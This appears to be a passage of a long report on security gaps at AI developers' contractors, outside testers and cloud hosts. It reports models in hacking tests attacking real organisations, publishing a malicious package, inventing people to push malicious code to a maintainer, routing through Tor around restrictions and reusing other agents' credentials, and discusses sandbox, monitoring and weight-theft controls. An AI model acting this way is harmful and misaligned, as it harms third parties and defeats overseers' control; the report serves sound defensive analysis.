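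Tom's Hardware reports that Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits over people's personal information and was losing business. Clients who leave a data company stop giving it new information, but they cannot get back what thieves have already taken. To make the stolen information useless, a developer has to change the practices it reveals, for example by giving new models unpredictable names and locations.

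Anthropic's 2025 policy required regular reviews of vendors' security. Such a review would mainly cover how well the vendor protects obviously sensitive information, such as passwords. A naming pattern does not look like a secret, and the rules about model weights do not cover it. The pattern became valuable only when someone combined it with a contractor's access. Keeping a model's location secret is a poor safeguard in any case, since unauthorised users who find the model should still be denied access.

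Press reports in June 2025 said that Scale AI, another large data company, had left documents from its clients' projects open to the public. A developer's contract can require confidentiality, but whoever sets a document's sharing permissions decides who can read it. Instructions for raters are especially hard to keep secret because every rater needs them. A rival could copy, for example, an instruction to reward a particular way of checking a proof.

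### Other developers

Anthropic says it published these failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That is one outlet's observation, and a developer might have checked privately and found nothing wrong. OpenAI's disclosures about its July incident concerned its own research evaluations, where safeguards were missing for a different reason. None of the security passages that METR quotes from the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mentions data contractors.

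Any developer could check its configuration for the fault Anthropic found. A member of the security team could log in with an ordinary contractor's account, send a request that the classifier should block, and see whether it is blocked and logged. On Anthropic's platforms, the request would have been neither blocked nor logged at any time in those eleven months.

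## Outside organisations that test unreleased models

Contractors used Anthropic's models without classifiers because of a mistake, but developers often give outside testers such models deliberately. During a test, the main barrier between the model and everyone else is a set of computers that the tester has configured.

### Why testers get weaker safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outside testers are useful because they can confirm a developer's own findings, use independent methods and add expertise the developer lacks. The government institutes and specialist firms that do this work often want to know the most a model could do in the wrong hands. A criminal who got around the classifiers would be using the model without safeguards, so the developer needs to know what it can do in that state before deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

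Cybersecurity tests are often capture-the-flag exercises. The tester builds a small network that imitates a company's systems, hides a piece of data (the "flag") on one machine, and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The weights normally stay with the developer, and the tester sends requests to the model over an interface, but the commands the model writes run in a sandbox on the tester's machines. If the model tries to attack a website outside the test, the developer's classifier would ordinarily block it. With the classifier off, the attack is stopped only if the sandbox has no route to that website or if someone is watching and intervenes.

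The models still have their safety training, which teaches them to avoid harmful actions. In the tests that went wrong in 2026, that training did not adequately make up for the missing safeguards. Anthropic later found that the classifiers it ships with its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

### One testing firm and four developers

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests the hacking abilities of unreleased models for several leading developers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned that their models had used an open internet connection in Irregular's test environment to break into the systems of real organisations.

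Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching its 141,006 runs. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six runs. Anthropic says it missed a fourth, from January, because it wanted to disclose quickly and relied on a model to find the relevant transcripts. The later search of about 481 million transcripts also covered training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking.

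Anthropic told the testing vendor Irregular about its incident on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its model had attacked a real website in the same way as Anthropic's (OpenAI, 2026). The Meta model involved was Muse Spark 1.1, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Google's incidents were the last to become public (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

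| Developer and model | What the model reached | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems, in January | September |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the invented target; the model opened a production database | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious software package it had published, then a security company's database | 30 July |
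| Anthropic, internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | 30 July |
| OpenAI, model not named | A website that shared its name with the invented target | 4 August |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | One company's systems | 5 August |
| Google, Gemini | Three companies' systems, in May | 18 September |

The rows overlap in at least one place. Irregular acknowledges that different developers' models attacked the same real domain. One small organisation therefore appears to have been attacked by some of the world's most capable models, one after another, because an engineer had picked its name for an exercise.

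Irregular told Google and the other affected developers about the incidents in late July. Google confirmed its three in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped itself in each case. But Gemini stopped only after it had guessed one company's password and used login details it found online to enter the systems of two others. The sealed environment should have prevented this, but it failed in all three cases.

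### Two explanations for the open connection

The companies, including Irregular, agree that nobody meant the models to reach the public internet, but they are less clear about how it happened. Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and in the same account called it a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. OpenAI and Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, and OpenAI added that the tests were supposed to be isolated. However, one of Sabin's sources said that tests of this kind typically did have internet access, and that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards and had different expectations of how the tests would run.

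A misconfiguration and a misunderstanding need different remedies. If everyone had agreed on a sealed environment and an engineer chose the wrong setting, Irregular could have caught the fault by comparing the settings with the agreed design. If Irregular's staff believed the design included some internet access, they would have found nothing wrong when making the same comparison. Only a check by the developer, or a written description that both sides had read, would have revealed the misunderstanding.

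The published accounts do not settle which it was, but they give some support to the misunderstanding. The first lesson in Irregular's postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, is that the company needs a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with customers, which would be an odd priority if the whole problem were one wrong setting. Irregular also argues there that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate them.

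The division of work also made the error easy to miss. Irregular built the environment and chose the invented company's name, while Anthropic wrote the prompt telling the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Both companies could do their parts properly and still produce a test whose instructions were false.

The false instructions affected the models' behaviour, though Anthropic has changed its mind about how much. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident with edited evidence. Hints that the systems were real made little difference,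 and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment.

### What each side left unchecked

Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner. Nobody carefully tested every path to the internet before the evaluations began or monitored the logs in real time. Both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag if it failed to reach its intended target.

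Irregular did not notice that its invented company shared a name with a real one. It normally checks for this, but says it missed the match because the real site was not widely known. That is a weak excuse, since anyone can look up whether a domain name is registered. Irregular also points out that someone can register a matching domain after a test has been written, and it now wants to repeat the check before each run.

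Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations across several models. Each of the seven Anthropic runs that went wrong took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In a 48-hour job, a reviewer who waited for a 34-hour run to finish would have at most 14 hours left to examine it, along with thousands of others. Developers are Irregular's customers, so they could presumably get more careful testing by allowing more time.

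According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so small samples of transcripts would miss them. This rate is a poor measure of the danger, however, because Irregular has not published how many of the simulations had an open connection. If a tenth did, the rate among them could have been as high as 1 in 1,000. The rate also depends on the models, and a more capable or persistent one might find the same opening far more often.

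Irregular's other explanation is that its logs are full of attacks by design. Ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test, so one harmful action is hard to pick out. This matters much less for network traffic, because in a sealed test any connection to a public address is wrong, whatever its purpose. An alarm on such connections would have worked without anyone having to judge what the model was doing, but only if both sides had agreed that the test was sealed.

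### Criticism of Irregular's postmortem

Irregular published its postmortem in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made their own announcements. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collected mostly hostile reactions from several security specialists. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the post "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling testing services.

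Irregular wrote that the disclosures all concerned one underlying issue from a single scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey who made the most specific objections, replied that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Anthropic's account supports that objection, since it describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular's post does not discuss one of these, the malicious software package. Irregular also never gave a total, only words such as "a handful".

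Woodward also noticed that the post gives three explanations for the clash of names: a human oversight, the real site's obscurity, and something that can happen when new domains appear. Irregular proposes regular rechecking, which would directly address only the last of these. The post does not identify who is responsible for the repairs or give any dates or criteria that outsiders could use to confirm them.

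Some of the criticism of Irregular's post goes too far. The post gave the 48-to-72-hour schedule and the 1-in-10,000 rate, useful details that Irregular's customers had left out of their own disclosures, though The Record reported that it contained nothing new. The Record also reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the affected third parties, but the current version of the post says they were told.

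Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the post, and had earlier declined to give details while its investigation continued. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports a more general defence from Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav. He said that the company had fixed the misconfiguration, that the models had done what the tests asked of them, and that they were "getting really good" at finding shortcuts. The last point is probably right, but it is a reason for stronger containment and does not explain why the connection was open.

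According to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore access until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular is also expanding its manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security.

### Open internet access at the UK's AI Security Institute

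The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, but it had opened the internet connection itself. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. The models had internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

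AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by models against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

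This was an exception in the sense that AISI had chosen the arrangement, but it lacked the substitute measure that should accompany an exception, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. The first alarm came on 28 July, three days after the activity began, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Mythos 5 was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. If it had attacked the project over an ordinary connection, the activity might have continued for longer. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alarm.

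AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used detailed network restrictions in all its other evaluations, but not in those where it told models to attack things. The software developer Simon Willison found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the report, and the attacks themselves "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off too. AISI used virtual machines to separate the models from its own systems, and no model tried to break through that barrier, but systems outside AISI were less well protected.

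Faulty instructions also made matters worse here. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the models could and could not use the internet. However, some models misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

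Testing several developers' models in one place created a further risk. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's model had left in public view. One of the Mythos 5 agents left public messages inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A model can therefore pick up tools from a competitor's model even when its own developer has set sensible conditions for it. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it.

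Anthropic and AISI published follow-up studies on 23 October. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes how Anthropic replayed the attack on the software project with parts of the record changed. With the record unchanged, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays. That fell to 13 per cent when the researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when it was given explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers.

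Clear limits at the start therefore help a tester far more than a warning halfway through. They are still not enough, since a model that attacks strangers 13 per cent of the time is unacceptable in a test that runs thousands of times. A monitor also has to be able to end the run, because a model that is already attacking will probably continue despite advice to stop.

### METR's two security incidents

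Testers also have things that thieves want, including access to unreleased models and confidential details of how developers build them. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in which outsiders tried to exploit its systems.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, using an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app, got an access key to a developer's models by asking one of the agents for it, and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free.

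The free credits help explain why METR took so long to notice, since there was no bill to attract attention and no way to set a spending limit on the key. Large evaluations also produce heavy usage and strange error messages, so METR's staff were used to both. METR's rule of separating staff by the sensitivity of their work limited the damage, because the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones. A stolen key to a model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

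That separation failed in the second incident. In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a database open to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but someone had put some sensitive outputs in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR's evidence suggests that the hackers had briefly tried the same page but did not discover how to exploit it.

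METR took the page offline when it first responded to the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a security lead, and tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines. It had a security certification before the incidents, so a developer that relied on the certificate would not have learned about the researcher's server. METR also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of models hacking third parties.

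### What Anthropic asks of testers

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The table lists these practices in the order a tester would follow them, with the failure each one addresses.

| Step | What the tester should do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seal the environment | Use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model; keep the access keys outside it; verify the settings before every evaluation | Irregular's open connection |
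| 2. Attack the sandbox | Have the model look for flaws in the set-up, then try to escape, offline and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox | The escape from OpenAI's own test environment in July |
| 3. Check the task | Confirm that the exercise can be solved | AISI's faulty prompts |
| 4. State the limits | List the permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt, as instructions | Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access |
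| 5. Watch the run | Give a monitor the limits and let it read the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic; alert a person and end the run if the model breaks them | AISI's three-day delay |

The wording in step 4 matters because a model that is told "You do not have internet access" when it does have access may conclude that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" makes sense whether or not the connection is open.

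Step 2 takes the longest. Anthropic wants testers to spend a long time on it before they begin testing, because a test may run thousands of times, and a rare escape could then become likely. A firm with 48 hours to deliver its results will struggle to do that. Unless developers lengthen their schedules, testers will be under pressure to shorten this step, since it has no effect on the results they are paid to produce.

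Some tests will still use the internet. For these, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Security specialists disagree about how common such tests should be. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) notes that technology firms have kept dangerous software in isolated sandboxes for a generation, so routine internet access would be a major change. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, thought following every existing best practice might no longer be enough.

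Both can be right, since basic controls would have prevented the Irregular incidents but not the escape of OpenAI's models in July. The sensible default is to keep the model offline and require testers to justify each exception, a policy AISI has adopted.

The practices cover only tests related to hacking. They do not apply to someone testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons with the relevant classifiers off. At the end of August, they also did not apply to the partners using Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for purposes other than evaluation, although Anthropic was preparing separate practices for them. The five steps mostly aim to stop models from escaping. Apart from the instruction to keep keys outside the sandbox, they include little that would keep out an intruder. A tester could follow all five and still lose a key from a researcher's personal server, as METR did.

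### Whether anyone verifies the new rules

Anthropic asks testers for a commitment. It resumed outside cybersecurity evaluations "with these practices in place" and had promised in July to do more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. But it has not described any inspection or test that would show whether a tester had left a connection open again. Irregular's customers had believed that its environment was sealed, and another unchecked assurance would leave them in much the same position.

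Anthropic could check some of this without relying on the tester. Every request to the model passes through Anthropic's interface, so the company could monitor the model's commands during a test. It already does something similar in its internal evaluations, where a classifier blocks escape attempts before the command runs. It could also have the model test the sandbox for an outside connection before each evaluation and report the result. Neither check would reveal every problem, but either would probably have revealed Irregular's open connection.

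OpenAI promised less, announcing on 4 August only that it would review its approach to outside testing over the following weeks. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and create clearer procedures for reporting incidents. The list is wider than Anthropic's and includes the credential problem that METR encountered, but it contains only subjects to consider, with no rules that a tester could break or an auditor could check.

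In October, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so they apply to a testing firm directly as well as through its customers. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, testers should allow only approved network connections, routed through a monitored gateway, and build in ways to shut agents down quickly. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

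The agencies also recommend independent external auditors, which neither Anthropic's practices nor OpenAI's announcement requires testers to use. The practices are voluntary, so a tester that ignores them faces no penalty unless its customers insist on compliance. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that contracts usually cover one engagement and leave out the tester's underlying infrastructure, so they may not help much at present.

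### METR's investigation and Irregular's white paper

Independent investigators might establish whether the open connection was a mistake or a misunderstanding. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts beyond the period of the incidents and allowed its own employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and both sides could agree to extend it. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident.

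METR had not published findings from either investigation by early December 2026. It released a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that it concerned the pace of Anthropic's research and was separate from the work on hacking incidents. The delay does not necessarily mean there is a problem, because Anthropic had promised METR as much time as it considered necessary. METR was quicker with OpenAI's internal incident, publishing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but that study focused on how the agents behaved. To explain the Irregular case, METR would also need to learn what two companies had told each other about a test environment, and it has an agreement with only one of them.

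By early December, Irregular had not published its promised white paper on how to run cybersecurity tests safely, and it had never given a release date. Irregular intended the paper to include standards for internet access during tests, and OpenAI had said in August that it would take part. Until this paper or something similar appears, each developer and tester must agree on internet access between themselves, which Anthropic and Irregular failed to do before the incidents.

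## Cloud providers, data centres and software suppliers

Unlike most outside testers, cloud companies store the model weights on machines they own, in buildings they guard. A developer that rents those machines can set its own accounts and permissions as strictly as it likes, but it has to trust the cloud company with the rest of the security.

### How a cloud company and a developer divide the work

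Cloud companies call this division the shared-responsibility model. Amazon calls its part "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers' systems separate. The customer handles "security in the cloud", which covers accounts, settings and data. The developer is therefore responsible if it leaves a storage folder open to the public, while the cloud company is responsible if someone steals a hard drive from a data centre.

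Responsibility for protecting model weights is harder to assign, because almost every step involves both the developer and the cloud provider. The developer stores the weights as an encrypted file. A machine that is about to serve the model requests the decryption key from a key service, which checks that the machine has permission. The machine then decrypts the file and loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips. Unless those chips encrypt their memory, the weights stay readable there for as long as the machine is serving the model. Encrypting the stored file therefore protects the weights from someone who steals the drive, but not from someone who can read the memory of a running machine.

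| Control | The cloud company's part | The developer's part | What can fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | Supplies the encryption and the key service | Decides which accounts may use the key | The service obeys the developer's permissions even when they are wrong |
| Custody of keys | Usually runs the hardware that holds the keys | Can keep the keys on its own hardware | Withdrawing a key does not recall weights that a machine has already decrypted |
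| Encryption in memory | Offers some machines whose chips support it | Has to choose those machines and check that the feature is on | Machines without the feature |
| Physical access | Guards the building and logs entry | Reads whatever records the contract allows | The developer cannot confirm that the records are complete |
| Administrators' rights | Limits what its own engineers can do | Limits what its own staff can do | Neither company controls the other's administrators |

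Encryption in memory matters most here because it can protect the weights from the cloud company itself. In this approach, called confidential computing, the chip encrypts what it holds and signs a statement of which software is running. The developer's key service releases the decryption key only if the statement matches what the developer expects. The cloud company's administrators could still switch the machine off but should not be able to read the weights.

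The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used such access to defeat Intel's and AMD's versions with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Chip makers generally leave defence against physical attacks to whoever secures the building, so the developer again depends on the cloud company to prevent them.

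### Which clouds host the leading models

According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, its main commercial models ran on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure, as well as on the service Anthropic sells directly. Versions for US national security work ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. OpenAI depended mostly on Microsoft in its early years, but by November 2025 it also had agreements to rent computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Google serves its Gemini models from its own data centres.

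Some cloud providers compete with the developers whose models they host. Google trains Gemini and hosts Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models. All three have invested in Anthropic, which gives them a financial reason to protect its secrets.

According to Anthropic, its misuse safeguards are fairly uniform across these clouds. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company first released a model under its stricter ASL-3 standard, describes the blocking classifiers as consistent across environments and the rules for exempting trusted users as uniform. Monitoring after the fact also covered every environment, with some technical differences. But in May 2025, the same month Anthropic made these statements, contractors began using models without the biological classifiers. The statements appear under the heading of third-party environments, which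 evidently did not include the contractors' platforms.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it did not monitor how people used the national security versions of its models. Instead, every user needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work inside an accredited government network. This documented exception may be the only arrangement a government would accept for classified work. However, a clearance is granted before the person uses the model, so it would not reveal that a cleared user had begun to misuse it.

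### What Anthropic asks of its hosts

Anthropic's 2025 account also states that outside partners must protect the weights with equivalent security controls. These include multi-factor login, code review by more than one person, role-based access, checks that nobody has altered the software, separation between customers, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and an approval step for access to deployed models.

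Several of Anthropic's own measures are missing from that list, most importantly its limit on outgoing data. The list may not be complete, but a cloud company would find this limit hard to copy because its data centres send out enormous amounts of legitimate traffic for thousands of customers. Anthropic's own limit also depends on a network that the host runs.

The physical security of data centres gets little attention. Anthropic treats an attack on a cloud company as one kind of supply-chain attack. The physical attacks it describes are office break-ins and pressure on employees, and in response it lists measures such as layers of office security and guest management. The hosts are responsible for securing the data centres, where the weights are. Anthropic describes outside audits of its own controls but no inspections of a host's controls.

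The ten controls that Anthropic lists in its February 2026 report also rely on the hosts. For example, Anthropic uses the cloud company's policy tools to stop anyone from writing weights to unapproved storage. Another control allows only approved, Anthropic-managed devices to log in to systems containing weights. Anthropic can enforce this for its own staff, but a cloud company's engineers maintain the underlying machines with their own devices and logins.

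### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had promised strong protection against attackers including "corporate espionage teams". Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold Claude in many regions, Habryka inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centres.

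Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft of the weights, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could also alter access logs or redirect a new installation to a machine it controlled. Anthropic would struggle to notice, since it probably had no cameras in the buildings and no access records safe from tampering by the host. Habryka concluded that a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty, and that Anthropic was therefore in breach of its policy.

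Habryka supported the technical step with a paper on confidential computing that Anthropic had published earlier in 2025 with Pattern Labs, the testing firm now called Irregular. He pointed out that most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centres, and took this as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not have them all. The inference is reasonable, though a company can write such a paper while introducing the measures itself without announcing it.

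Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the clouds Habryka named, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's approval. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change to the policy, which removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, addressed the concern.

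Clinton's two answers are compatible, but they offer different kinds of reassurance. Anthropic could apply every ASL-3 control in every cloud and still have none that would stop an attack by the data centre's owner.

### Who counts as an insider

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also replied that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. The dispute then shifted to the meaning of "insider". The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", but did not say whether the person had to work for Anthropic.

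Habryka thought an insider was an employee of Anthropic or at most one of its contractors. Karnofsky found it natural to include anyone with authorised access, wherever they worked, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka argued that on this broader reading, Anthropic could give its weights to a competitor's chief executive and still comply, because that person would become an insider. Karnofsky argued that people with authorised access pose similar security problems wherever they work, and that companies already have reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

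Habryka estimated that the broad definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to weights. Habryka replied that authorisation did not matter, because the policy's wording covered access to the machines and a thief would not be limited to authorised actions.

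Karnofsky then conceded part of this. He said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the policy used the wider wording. He now thought the standard should stop attacks by cloud staff who had access to the machines but no authority to use the weights. The table compares the positions.

| Person | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's first reply | Karnofsky's later reply |
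|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud employee with authorised access to the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud employee who can reach the machines but has no such authority | Covered | Apparently excluded | Covered |
| Cloud executive who could order a theft | Covered | Excluded | Depends on whether the executive has authorised access |

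This changed the question from wording to engineering, specifically whether Anthropic's controls stop someone who can reach the machine but has no permission to read what is on it. Karnofsky's impression was that they do, though he said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. Habryka still thought they probably do not.

Another exclusion might have served Anthropic better. The standard also left out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop attacks from previously unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that this exclusion did not cover Amazon and Google, because a company needs no such attack to steal from its own data centre, and because a list that included them would be much longer than ten. But the wording excludes groups based on their capabilities, whatever method they use, and few private organisations have more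 money or security talent than Google. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this exclusion, which would have been an awkward defence because it would mean that the standard did not protect the weights from the companies holding them.

### How likely is theft by a host?

Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI ability. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought the idea absurd because the theft would be a felony and Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where executives took a huge legal risk for a smaller gain.

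Karnofsky's and Hodak's point is a persuasive reason not to worry much, but it does not show that Anthropic met the standard. The standard required protection against certain attackers, whether or not they were likely to try. A developer may sensibly decide to trust Google, but it should then record that as an exception, which is close to Habryka's suggestion of an explicit carve-out for major cloud companies.

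Another participant in the discussion argued that criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes a large group of insiders may also be weak against criminals who impersonate them. This applies to cloud staff too. Such an attack needs no executive's approval and is more likely than a theft ordered by Google's management.

### Evidence that would settle it

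Anthropic could easily resolve the question of definition by stating which roles at each cloud company have authorised access to weights and roughly how many people hold those roles. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. But in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders as people with access to systems that process the weights, without saying whose employees it meant. It also still listed corporate espionage among the threats it protects against.

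Testing is needed to find out whether a host's staff could extract Claude's weights. An independent team could try this on an ordinary rack running Claude in one of the hosts' data centres, using the access that a technician or manager would have. Anthropic could also publish the share of its computing capacity at each host that keeps weights encrypted in memory. If the figure were 100 per cent at two hosts and 40 per cent at a third, readers would know which host was weaker without learning how to exploit the weakness.

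Amazon says its Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its rented machines, gives no employee a way to read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". Another commenter cited this review against Habryka, who answered that it did not consider someone with unlimited time with the hardware. NCC Group examined the architecture and the commands available to Amazon's administrators, so its review, which covers only Amazon, is good evidence that Nitro would stop a dishonest administrator using those commands but weak evidence that it would stop one who physically tampers with the machines.

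Comparing security across hosts seems more urgent since Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to rud.is, Anthropic said that protecting weights is becoming harder partly because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security maturity varies. It also expected thieves to become more interested in the weights as it closed off easier ways of copying a model's abilities, such as collecting its answers in bulk. The report lists the same ten controls as in February, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which, so readers cannot tell whether all six apply fully at every host.

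A developer can reduce its exposure by sending its best models to fewer places. If each data centre had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of having the weights stolen, a model in forty data centres would face about a 3.9 per cent annual chance of theft (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), and a model in three would face about 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's August report mentions an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company does not plan to release. Keeping it internal should let Anthropic run it in far fewer places than a commercial model. thezvi is still uneasy that its protection stops at ASL-3, because the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

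### Microsoft's uneven safeguards

Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Google's or Amazon's, but said he was not confident. The best public evidence about Microsoft concerns its login systems. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024. Hackers whom the Board tied to China had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

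The hackers had obtained a key Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge these passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021, but it still worked in 2023.

The Board traced this to a difference between Microsoft's business and consumer systems. Microsoft replaced the signing keys for its business systems automatically, but replaced those for its consumer systems by hand. After a manual replacement contributed to a large outage in 2021, it stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether, and it had no alarm to warn staff when a key became too old. Suspending the work was sensible in the short term, but nobody put a substitute in place or set a date for resuming it.

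An old consumer key should still not have worked on business email. It did because two Microsoft teams were confused about which of them was responsible for a security check. The email engineers assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of account a pass belonged to, but they had to add that check themselves.

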